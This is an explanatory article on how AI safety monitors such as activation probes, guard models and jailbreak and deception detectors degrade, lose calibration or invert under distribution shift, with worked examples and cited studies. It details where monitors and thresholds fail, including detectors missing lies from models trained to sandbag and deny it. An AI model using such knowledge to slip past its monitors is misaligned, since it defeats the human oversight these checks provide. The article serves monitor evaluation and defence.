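# Telling degraded, miscalibrated and inverted AI safety monitors apart when the data changes

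## What a safety monitor does and the three ways it fails on new data

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations for danger, with higher scores meaning more danger. Developers of large language models run monitors on user traffic to catch requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and on the models themselves to catch unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. They train a monitor on examples labelled harmful or benign, then use it on unlabelled cases, which always differ somewhat from the training examples. A distribution shift is any difference between the data on which developers trained and calibrated a monitor and the data it now scores. Most shifts have ordinary causes, such as new users who write in another language, longer conversations, or a new product that brings in a new kind of request.

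A shift in the data can leave a monitor degraded, miscalibrated or inverted. A degraded monitor ranks cases closer to chance, so its score is less informative about harm. A miscalibrated monitor still ranks cases well, but its probabilities no longer match the actual rates of harm, or its fixed threshold no longer produces the same error rates. An inverted monitor ranks harmful cases below benign ones. These conditions need different repairs, but the number of alarms, the figure an operator is most likely to have, can be almost the same for an uninformative monitor and an inverted one.

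### Probes, guard models and thresholds

The common kinds of monitor are probes and guard models. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest design. The probe takes the activations at one layer in the middle of the model, multiplies each token's numbers by learned weights and adds them up. It then averages the results over all the tokens, adds a constant, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation because the language model already has to compute its activations. The work informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. Some probes keep a running score instead of an average. The one in *Monitoring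 Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) produces a harm score at each token and raises a flag at the first token whose score exceeds the alert threshold.

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to label conversations safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, catalogues a number of them. They take in a user's prompt or a model's response, together with a list of risk categories, and return a label in words; some add a numerical score or an explanation. Where the output is only a word, an operator can still recover a score. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) sets out how. Before it writes its label, the guard model computes a raw number, or logit, for every token it could write next. Call the logits for the two label words z(unsafe) and z(safe). Then

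p(unsafe) = exp(z(unsafe)) / (exp(z(unsafe)) + exp(z(safe))).

A monitor's score can be used to block prompts only after someone picks a threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to score a set of benign calibration prompts, decide what share of them the operator can tolerate flagging, and set the threshold at the score that only that share exceeds. If the share is 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the benign scores. The calculation uses no harmful examples, so the threshold is only as good as the match between the calibration prompts and real benign traffic.

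Systems differ in what they do when a score crosses the threshold. The bluntest response is to block. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when its probability of being unsafe reaches 0.43, sends it for review when no class has a probability above 0.55, and otherwise lets it through. Other systems run a second check first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags as cyber-related to a separate language-model classifier. The two verdicts together determine whether to block. On most interfaces, an older model then handles the flagged request. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, accepting the probe's verdict at very low and very high scores and using a language model only for the cases in between. With about 8 percent of cases passed on, the combination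 made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide.

A monitor can also log cases and raise alerts while the work continues. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers mentions misalignment monitoring that runs asynchronously and triggers alerts when necessary. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers, used inside the company, that run at every token a model produces and escalate to automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

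The consequences of a monitor's mistake depend on the action it triggers. As Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* argues, a first stage can tolerate more false alarms when a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. But escalation doesn't help with a harmful case that the first stage scored too low, because the second stage only receives what the first stage flags.

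### Recall, AUROC and calibration in a stream of 10,000 transcripts

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful, so the prevalence of harm (its share of all cases) is 1 percent. The benign transcripts' scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The harmful transcripts' scores follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. These are raw scores, not yet converted to probabilities. The operator has set the threshold at 1.645 so that 5 percent of benign scores lie above it.

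The false positive rate is the share of benign transcripts that the monitor flags, here 5 percent (495 of the 9,900). Recall is the share of harmful transcripts that it flags, here 64 percent (64 of the 100). Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, here about one in nine (64 of 559). Precision is low even though the monitor is decent, because benign transcripts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so even a 5 percent false positive rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags.

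Recall and the false positive rate both change with the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any one threshold or on prevalence. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls, and the area under it equals the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one, with ties counting one half. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) interprets AUROC the same way for harm monitors. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, a random one 0.5, and a perfectly backwards one 0. In the example, the difference between a harmful score and a benign score is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive 92 percent of the time and the AUROC is 0.92.

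Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. A monitor that outputs probabilities is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability 0.3, 30 percent are harmful, and likewise for every other value. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and how often the classifier was right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The raw scores in the example convert exactly. For two normal curves one standard deviation wide, centred at 0 and 2, Bayes' rule gives

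log-odds of harm = 2 × score − 2 + ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 2 × score − 6.6.

A transcript that scores exactly at the threshold has a 3.5 percent chance of being harmful. The chance is 36 percent at a score of 3 and 50 percent at a score of about 3.3.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Applying a strictly increasing function to every score, such as subtracting 1.5, doubling, or squashing into the range from 0 to 1, preserves that order. Each harmful case still scores above the same benign cases as before, so AUROC stays the same. The probabilities do change, since a function that maps 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the estimated probability of harm from 30% to 10%. The set of flagged cases can also change if the threshold stays where it was, but an operator who knows the function can apply it to the threshold as well and get the old decisions back.

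The argument holds only if the function is strictly increasing and the same for all cases. Rounding every score to "safe" or "unsafe" creates ties and so loses ranking information. A shift that lowers the scores of harmful transcripts but not benign ones also damages the ranking, because it doesn't apply the same function to both.

### What can change in the data

Statisticians sort distribution shifts into three kinds by what changes. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the chance that any given input is harmful stays the same. For example, more security professionals sign up, and the share of prompts about malware rises. In label shift, the proportion of harmful inputs changes, but harmful and benign inputs each look the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, so the same text that counted as benign last year counts as harmful now,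 perhaps because the developer rewrote its policy.

Suppose label shift raises the number of harmful transcripts from 100 to 500 out of 10,000. AUROC stays at 0.92, recall at 64 percent and the false positive rate at 5 percent, because each depends only on how scores are distributed within the harmful group and within the benign group. The monitor now flags about 319 harmful and 475 benign transcripts, so its precision rises from 11 to 40 percent. But its probabilities are now too low. A transcript at the threshold used to have a 3.5 percent chance of being harmful and now has a 16 percent chance. Adding the same constant to every log-odds corrects this. The constant is the logarithm of the new overall odds of harm divided by the old, which is 1.65 here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) applies a similar log-odds correction to a case where the unsafe share of traffic rises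 to 35 percent and the model has not been retrained.

The kind of shift doesn't determine how a monitor fails. A monitor reduces a whole transcript to one score. Covariate shift leaves each transcript's chance of harm unchanged, but it can change which transcripts receive a given score, and therefore the chance of harm at that score. Depending on which inputs arrive, this can produce any of the three failures, often because of a feature that was only correlated with harm in the training data. The size of the change in the inputs doesn't determine the failure either. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), a forecasting study on financial data, found one test period in which the ranking was backwards, with an AUROC of 0.137, even though the input features had moved less than in another period where the ranking held up. This is a single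 period with no significance test, and the study didn't involve language models, but it shows that this can happen.

### Degraded, miscalibrated, inverted

A monitor is degraded if its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases, has moved from its old value towards 0.5 on the new data. The loss can be partial or total. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* measures the loss from rewording requests by subtracting the AUROC on the reworded versions from the AUROC on the originals, so 0 means that rewording made no difference. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, found a total loss in one detector that judges whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when they applied it to other languages.

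A value of 0.48 is best read as chance, not as evidence of an inversion. A monitor with no information will land slightly below 0.5 about as often as slightly above, and with 100 harmful cases and thousands of benign ones, the standard error is about 0.03. Mohammad and colleagues also traced over 80 percent of their detectors' instability to random seeds rather than to any shift in the data, which is another reason not to read much into a difference of 0.02.

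A shift in the data does not always degrade a monitor. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) were trained on synthetic conversations and still reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on real-world datasets unlike their training data.

A monitor is miscalibrated if it still ranks well but either its stated probabilities no longer match how often harm occurs, or its fixed threshold no longer delivers the false positive rate or recall for which the operator chose it. Label shift, as above, makes the probabilities wrong but leaves the threshold's error rates unchanged. If benign traffic instead shifts towards borderline requests, more of it will cross the threshold, even if every stated probability is still correct. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, makes the same distinction from an engineering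 perspective. Standard calibration methods target the probability of a class, but users of a security detector often need each score to correspond to a constant false positive rate, so Berlin builds a separate method for that.

The threshold form is easy to find in tests of jailbreak detectors, which monitor for prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5 percent false positive rate on a curated set of benign instructions, then applied them to benign prompts from real users. For one detector, MTK, the actual rate was between 11.6 and 27.2 percent across four language models. On 9,900 benign transcripts, that would mean roughly 1,150 to 2,700 false alarms instead of 495. The thresholds were too low because the curated prompts scored lower than real ones. Resetting them on real prompts brought the rate back to around 5 percent, but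 detection suffered on one of the models, Llama-2. The original threshold had flagged nearly a quarter of benign prompts there, and raising it cut the share of jailbreak prompts detected from 96.5 to 57 percent, averaged over twelve families of them.

In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) separately measured ranking, probabilities and thresholds for a score that detects harmful intent in prompts. From familiar data to paraphrases of the same sort of prompt, the score's AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.858 and its expected calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.203. On a different dataset the AUROC was 0.85, and moving the threshold alone raised F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.56 to 0.66. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* claims that calibration generally degrades before accuracy does. It supports this only with a worked example, which cannot establish a general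 pattern, but the measurements of Luo and colleagues are consistent with it. They also suggest that real monitors rarely fail in only one way, since this one lost some ranking ability and much of its calibration.

A monitor is inverted if its AUROC on the new data is below 0.5 by more than sampling noise can explain. Luo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.228 after translating prompts into Japanese. They don't count this as clean evidence, because the translation had made the prompts more similar in register and other ways of reading out the same signal gave different, even lower values. An average can hide an inversion. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, a version of the detector HiddenDetect adapted to the model Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.090 on one of twelve families of jailbreak prompts, but its mean over all twelve was 0.591, which would suggest a weak but harmless monitor.

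Degraded and inverted monitors usually give wrong probabilities too, but the word "miscalibrated" is best reserved for monitors that still rank cases well, because recalibration can fix only those. Recalibration applies an increasing function to the monitor's scores. This doesn't change the order of the cases, so it can't restore a lost ranking or reverse a backwards one.

### The same alarms from two different failures

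Each failure changes only the scores of the 10,000 transcripts. There are still 100 harmful ones, and the threshold is still 1.645.

| Monitor | Mean benign score | Mean harmful score | AUROC | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Share of alarms that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0 | 2 | 0.92 | 64 | 495 | 11% |
| Degraded | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 5 | 495 | 1% |
| Miscalibrated | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | about 13 | about 8 | 60% |
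| Inverted | 0 | −1 | 0.24 | about 0.4 | 495 | 0.1% |

In the degraded case, the scores for harmful traffic have fallen until they have the same distribution as the scores for benign traffic. The chance of harm is then 1 percent at every score, and the flagged traffic is a random sample of all traffic.

The miscalibrated monitor has all its old scores lowered by 1.5. It misses 87 harmful transcripts, but reviewers may well be pleased with it, because more than half of the transcripts they receive are now harmful, up from one in nine. The drop in alarms, from 559 to about 21, reveals the problem. Lowering the threshold to 0.145 recovers all of the lost recall, because it flags exactly the transcripts that the old threshold did. The probabilities are also too low until someone corrects the scores. A transcript that used to score 3, with a 36 percent chance of harm, now scores 1.5, which the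 old conversion puts at under 3 percent.

The example assumes that scores follow normal curves of equal width, which ties recall closely to AUROC. Real scores may not fit this pattern. Tehabsim and colleagues found a family of jailbreak prompts on which the detector MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on Llama-3, almost the same as the intact monitor here, but it caught only 0.2 percent of the family at its 5 percent threshold. Two normal curves with that AUROC would have put more than half of the family above the threshold. On another model, detection of the same family rose from 11 to 100 percent as the false positive rate rose from 5.4 to 7.6 percent, because the scores were bunched just under the threshold. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee high recall at a strict threshold, and the example is meant to distinguish the failures, not to predict how many cases a given monitor will catch.

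The degraded and inverted monitors are the two to worry about, and a count of alarms cannot tell them apart. The degraded monitor raises 500 alarms and the inverted one about 495, but chance alone moves the number of benign alarms by around 22 (one standard deviation) between batches of this size. The drop from the intact monitor's 559 might not worry anyone either. If every harmful user had left, an intact monitor would flag 5 percent of 10,000 benign transcripts, which is also 500, so a complete failure of the monitor could be mistaken for a fall in harmful use.

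For the people reading the flagged transcripts, though, the degraded and inverted monitors have very different effects. A random sample of 495 transcripts would contain about five harmful ones, and the degraded monitor's flags contain about as many, so they waste reviewers' time but are no worse than chance. The inverted monitor's flags contain 0.4 harmful transcripts on average, about a twelfth as many, and in two batches out of three they contain none. Many of the harmful transcripts instead get low scores, which nobody reviews. About 26 of the 100 score below −1.645, among the 5 percent or so that the monitor rates safest. A system with two thresholds, of the kind Kramár and colleagues describe, clears low-scoring transcripts without a second check. If the probe in such a system is inverted, the better language model behind it will see few of the cases it was installed to catch.

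## How a shift weakens, rescales or reverses a monitor's signal

A monitor learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the benign ones, even if it has little to do with harm. If the harmful examples happen to be longer, a monitor can do well in training partly by measuring length. Length is a shortcut feature in this case: it correlates with the label in training but isn't what the monitor is supposed to detect. How well the monitor does on new data depends a good deal on whether length still correlates with harm there.

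Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested how well a classifier can perform using shortcuts alone. They studied probes that look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider has planted in the emails, files or web pages an AI agent reads. They gave a simple classifier seven numbers about each case, all describing its position in the conversation or the lengths of its texts. On the usual test, this classifier had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, and the probes had between 0.97 and 1.00, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that a probe detects injections. When Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection, the probes' median AUROC was 0.87, which suggests that the probes had learned something about injections. But at the default threshold, the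 probes also flagged a median of 80 percent of the injection-free cases.

### Three failures from two features

Suppose a monitor's score is the sum of a core feature, which reflects harm itself, and a shortcut feature that counts double:

score = core + 2 × shortcut.

In the training data, benign cases average 0 on both the core feature and the shortcut, while harmful cases average 0.5 on the core feature and 1 on the shortcut. Within each class, the two features vary around their averages with independent normal noise with standard deviation 1.

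The average harmful case then scores 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 2.5 points above the average benign one. The noise in a single score has a variance of 1 + 2² = 5, so the difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has a variance of 10. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ((d_core + 2 × d_shortcut) / √10).

Each d is the gap between the harmful and benign averages on that feature, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In training, the gaps are 0.5 and 1, and the AUROC is 0.79.

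When features have equal and independent noise, the best ranking weights each one in proportion to its gap, so the shortcut, whose gap is twice as large, should get double the weight. A monitor that used only the core feature would have an AUROC of 0.64. A developer who compared the two monitors on held-out data from the same source would pick the one with the shortcut, which is the better monitor on that data.

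Suppose that on new data the core feature works as well as before, but the shortcut changes. If the shortcut stops tracking harm, its gap is 0 and the AUROC is Φ(0.5 / √10), or 0.56. The core feature alone would do better, because the shortcut now adds only noise, at double weight. If the shortcut's relation to harm reverses, so that harmful cases average 1 lower on it, the gap in the combined score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 and the AUROC is 0.32.

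Suppose also that the operator has set the threshold at 3.68, a score that 5 percent of benign training cases exceed. The table gives the results at that threshold for several changes in the shortcut.

| Shortcut on the new data | AUROC | Benign flagged | Harmful flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.79 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 higher for every case | 0.79 | 23% | 64% |
| 1 lower for every case | 0.79 | 0.6% | 8% |
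| Harmful cases drop to the benign average | 0.56 | 5% | 8% |
| Benign cases rise to the harmful average | 0.56 | 23% | 30% |
| The two averages swap | 0.32 | 23% | 8% |

Recall is 8 percent in three of these rows, and the monitor is miscalibrated in one, degraded in another and inverted in the last. An operator who ran the monitor only on known harmful cases couldn't tell them apart. The three differ in how many benign cases the operator has to flag to get recall back to 30 percent. If every score has simply dropped by 2, the operator lowers the threshold by 2 and again flags 5 percent of benign cases. That share rises to 23 percent if harmful cases have lost the shortcut, and to 56 percent if the averages have swapped.

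The shift also makes the monitor's probabilities wrong. In training, each extra point of score adds 0.5 to the log-odds of harm, so a case that scores 4 points above another has about 7 times the odds of being harmful. Once the shortcut stops predicting harm, each point adds only 0.1, and the same 4 points multiply the odds by 1.5. After a swap, each point subtracts 0.3, so the case that scores 4 points higher has 70 percent lower odds.

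### When every score moves together

Adding the same constant to every score, as in the second and third rows of the table, does not change AUROC but puts a fixed threshold in the wrong place. Something similar happens to real monitors when someone updates the underlying language model. A probe takes the model's activations as input, so a new model version is a distribution shift for the probe even if users send the same prompts.

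Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1 percent of benign ones, and then replaced the model with a later version while leaving the probe and threshold unchanged. Across 18 such comparisons on public models, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between half and double its original value in seven. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. In the comparison where the rate fell by more than half, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct, recall dropped from 0.738 to 0.365. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons, so a check on ranking would have missed these changes in false positive rate and recall.

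Eight of the ten large rises came from the first nine comparisons, most of which went from a base model to a version trained to follow instructions. Shire and Kim don't conclude that this kind of update is worse, because the later comparisons also used different data and a different input format. They found that the change in the average benign score didn't fully account for the new false positive rates, and that they also needed the change in the spread of those scores. With both, they reproduced the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90 percent of 63 comparisons. The ranking could survive because neither adding a constant to all the scores nor stretching them by a common factor changes their order.

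A fixed threshold can also make a better monitor look worse. Kale and Vishwanath retrained their probes with added harmless examples that matched the attacks in position and formatting, so that those shortcuts no longer predicted the label. In applications absent from the training data, the retrained probes ranked attacks without special formatting better than the originals did, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. But they gave lower scores overall, and at the default threshold they caught 58 percent of those attacks, compared with 95 percent for the originals.

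A monitor's threshold may be wrong even before the data changes. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested whether probes could tell a model's deceptive responses from honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt one of these probes for *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe's score for a response is the average over all its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. Correcting this cut recall on one dataset from 96 to 73.2 percent at a nominal false positive rate of 1 percent, without changing how the probe ranked responses.

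### The condition for a reversal

The formula for two features extends to any monitor that adds up weighted features, as a linear probe does. Call the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the gaps between the harmful and benign averages on the new data. Harmful cases score lower on average than benign ones when

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … < 0.

If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is below 0.5 exactly when harmful cases score lower on average than benign ones. More noise moves AUROC closer to 0.5 but never past it. If the scores have long tails, the averages can mislead, so one has to use the definition of an inverted monitor, which is that a random harmful case scores below a random benign one more often than above it.

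A monitor whose features all stop working ends up at 0.5. It falls below 0.5 only if at least one feature points the wrong way, strongly enough to outweigh the features that still point the right way. A small reversal may be enough. In the two-feature model, the sum is negative as soon as the shortcut's gap falls below −0.25, a quarter of its original size in the opposite direction. If the shortcut's weight were 4 instead of 2, the gap would only have to fall below −0.125.

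The financial forecasting study mentioned earlier, which had an AUROC of 0.137 in one test period, may be a real case of this. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* attributes the result to a momentum signal that held up and a volatility signal that had temporarily reversed. The strongest individual signals still predicted in the right direction, and the same period was predictable at a shorter forecasting horizon, where the AUROC was 0.868. But the explanation is a conjecture, because the study didn't test how the model combined the two signals.

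In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on many kinds of true and false statements and tested each probe on the other kinds. A linear probe's weights form a direction in the space of activations, so they could compare each probe with one trained on the new data by taking the cosine of the angle between the two. When they gave more weight to directions in which the test activations vary a lot, the cosine predicted the first probe's AUROC on the new data with an R² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. They leave the theory of this close fit to future work, but the condition above explains at least the cosine's sign. If the second probe is the best linear one for the new data and the noise is normal, the weighted cosine is negative exactly when the weighted sum of gaps is negative. An operator can't use this as an early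 warning, because training the second probe requires labelled examples from the new data.

The same study contains a reversal with a known cause, which the experimenters built into one dataset. A prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers labelled true statements as lies because they went against the instruction. Probes trained on this data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, because they had partly learned to treat literal truth as a sign of lying. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored near chance on this dataset, at about 0.55. They weight the features differently, so their weighted sum needn't be negative as well. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each kind.

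### Reversals nobody planned

A study posted on an online forum in August 2026 found an unplanned reversal in deception probes. Its author used three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In one, the model plays a role that may involve lying. In another, it may conceal insider trading, and in the third it may sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Using five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the author trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other two. On held-out examples from the probes' own datasets, the mean AUROC for each model was between 0.88 and 0.91. Over the 30 transfers to another dataset, the mean was 0.468.

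That average looks like a plain loss of information, but it hides a consistent pattern. All five probes trained on roleplaying ranked sandbagging backwards:

| Model | AUROC, roleplaying to sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.273 |

The standard errors were between 0.012 and 0.016, so sampling noise can't account for any of these values.

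It is less clear what these results show about deception. A model with 70 billion parameters wrote all the responses, and the small models only read them, so the probes were picking up how one model represents another's deception. The two datasets also differ in form, since the roleplaying responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. Probes trained on sandbagging had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model, which suggests that something simpler than deception separates the two classes in that dataset. A shortcut whose relation to the label reverses between the datasets would be consistent with the results, but the author didn't identify one. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), which also reports deception probes that collapse under shift, argues that models encode deception through many weak features instead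 of a simple direction. The five results share the same 287 training dialogues and the same test set, so they are better read as one reversal that holds across five models than as five independent reversals.

It may not even hold across methods. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried the same transfer on Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the lowest value in the table, and got an AUROC of 0.606. They used activations from a deeper layer, chosen because probes had transferred best there in earlier work, and prepared the data differently. Neither study tested which of these differences mattered.

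The layer is a plausible candidate, judging by results from another kind of probe. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to estimate whether a model's answer is reliable, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative values are worse than chance. For one probe design on Llama-3.1-8B, a probe reading a middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar short-answer data, and one reading the top layer scored 0.54. After training on a different dataset for the same task, the middle-layer probe scored 0.26 and the top-layer probe −0.12. The −0.12 is close enough to zero that it might be chance, but the gap between the two layers was still 0.38, compared with 0.09 on familiar data.

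Reversals also occur in out-of-distribution detectors, which are trained to score how unlike the training data a case is rather than how harmful it is. Wisell and Sekeh (2026), in *SABRE*, applied nine such detectors to images, using CLIP, a fixed model that links images to text. Four of them rely on how confidently or closely the model matches an image to the names of known classes. When the known classes were everyday objects, these four picked out unfamiliar photographs with AUROCs from 0.845 to 0.992. When the known classes were types of colorectal tissue and the unfamiliar images showed other tissue, their AUROCs were 0.299, 0.312, 0.436 and 0.460. The two lowest are clear reversals. The highest is less certain, because the tests used 250 images of each kind, and at that size chance alone moves AUROC by about 0.026.

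The other five detectors measure how far an image lies from the known ones in the model's internal representation. They scored 0.751 to 0.796 on the same tissue, so the representation did contain the information. The direction of the signal also changed with the source of the images and the size of the model. On images of the same tissue types from other scanners and hospitals, the detector that had scored 0.436 scored 0.677. With a larger version of CLIP, the worst single detector on the first tissue dataset was at chance (0.496) rather than below it.

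*Testing the Test* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, describes one way a detector's scores can reverse without any shortcut. Researchers often build a test by treating one class as the anomaly and all the others as normal. The normal data is then a mixture of very different things, some of them rare. If the anomaly class looks like the common normal cases, a detector that measures distance from the normal data will give it low scores and the rare normal cases high ones. A monitor that treats unusual requests as suspicious could fail in the same way if harmful requests began to look ordinary and benign ones became more varied.

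### A sound score judged against the wrong outcome

The gaps in the condition for a reversal depend on which cases count as harmful. A score can therefore be reversed without any change in the data if people validate it against one quantity but use it to measure another. Luo and colleagues studied this in an experiment separate from their tests on paraphrased and translated prompts. Their score measures the harmful intent of a request, but whether the request leads to harmful output also depends on the model that answers it.

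Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 benign goals and wrote two versions of each, a plain request and an altered one. They spread the alterations evenly over both classes so an alteration couldn't reveal the label. Llama-3.1-8B then answered every request, and a guard model classified each answer as harmful or not. The score separated harmful from benign intent with an AUROC of 0.936 on the plain requests and 0.803 on the altered ones.

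Of the 100 altered harmful requests, 27 produced harmful output. The score was fairly good at identifying requests with harmful aims, but among these 100 it tended to rank the 27 that succeeded below the 73 that failed, with an AUROC of 0.220 (95 percent confidence interval 0.109 to 0.343). The alterations didn't cause this reversal, because it also appeared among the plain harmful requests, where the AUROC was 0.128, though only five of those succeeded.

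A fairly natural explanation is that the model tends to refuse requests it detects as harmful. The harmful requests it answers would then mostly be ones in which it detects little harm, and a score computed from its internals would tend to be low for those requests. Luo and colleagues suggest more loosely that altering a request may weaken the features behind the score and separately change what determines whether the model complies. They say their experiment can't single out one cause.

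The reversal affects which requests a filter built on the score blocks. With the threshold set for a 5 percent false positive rate, the filter blocked 42.5 percent of the harmful requests that would have failed anyway, but only 14.8 percent (4 of 27) of those that would have succeeded. Most of the requests it blocked were harmful ones that the model was going to refuse. As a result, the share of harmful requests that produced harmful output rose from 27 percent overall to 35 percent among those that passed the filter. The filter still stopped four harmful outputs, about 2.6 times as many as blocking requests at random would have stopped for the same number of false alarms.

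As a control, Luo and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same internal features, using the outcome as the label instead of the intent. Its AUROC for outcomes was 0.930 on requests whose goals it hadn't seen in training, and 0.875 when the type of alteration was also new. The same procedure gave 0.497 with shuffled labels, so the result isn't an artefact of having many features and few cases. On a separate collection of natural prompts, the AUROC was 0.725. The features therefore contained information about outcomes, but the original score had been trained to detect intent.

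The labels should be treated with caution because no human checked them. A second automated judge counted only 14 successes, all of them among the 27, but the score's AUROC for outcomes was again 0.220. Luo and colleagues also crossed the scores from three models with the outputs of the same three. The AUROC's confidence interval lay wholly below 0.5, the level of chance, in six of the nine combinations. The other three intervals included 0.5, so they weren't evidence that the score works.

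### Lost from the score, or lost altogether

Other monitors' performance falls towards chance but stays above it. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on models that lied because a prompt told them to, and on models that had learned to lie through further training. For the second group, they trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as underperforming on maths questions in English, and to deny it when asked. They kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, so that a false answer would be a lie.

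Two of the detectors are probes: one follows the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the other reads the model's activations when it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". A third detector uses the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so random guessing scores 0.50.

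| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the response | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the follow-up answer | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first row combines two failures. The AUROC fell to 0.75, which is a real loss, but if the scores for each class followed normal curves of equal width, the best threshold would still give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. The probe got only 0.52 because its threshold, set on ordinary answers to a general set of instructions, was also misplaced.

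Training seems to have made lies harder to detect for only one of the three detectors, the follow-up probe. The trained models also lied about different things from the prompted ones. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce one of the trained behaviours (hiding that the model knows the user's gender), the probe on the response had an AUROC of only 0.68 and the unrelated questions 0.65 to 0.70, so these two detectors did poorly on this kind of lie even without the training. The follow-up probe kept an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted version, so its loss on the trained version seems to come from the training. A language model that read the other model's reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

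A fall in AUROC shows that a monitor's score has lost information, but the activations may still contain it. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on roleplaying that had an AUROC of only 0.606 on sandbagging. They then trained a second probe on sandbagging, restricted to the 100 directions in which the roleplaying activations vary most, and it reached 0.869 on held-out examples. The activations therefore still distinguished honest from deceptive responses quite well, but the first probe used the wrong direction.

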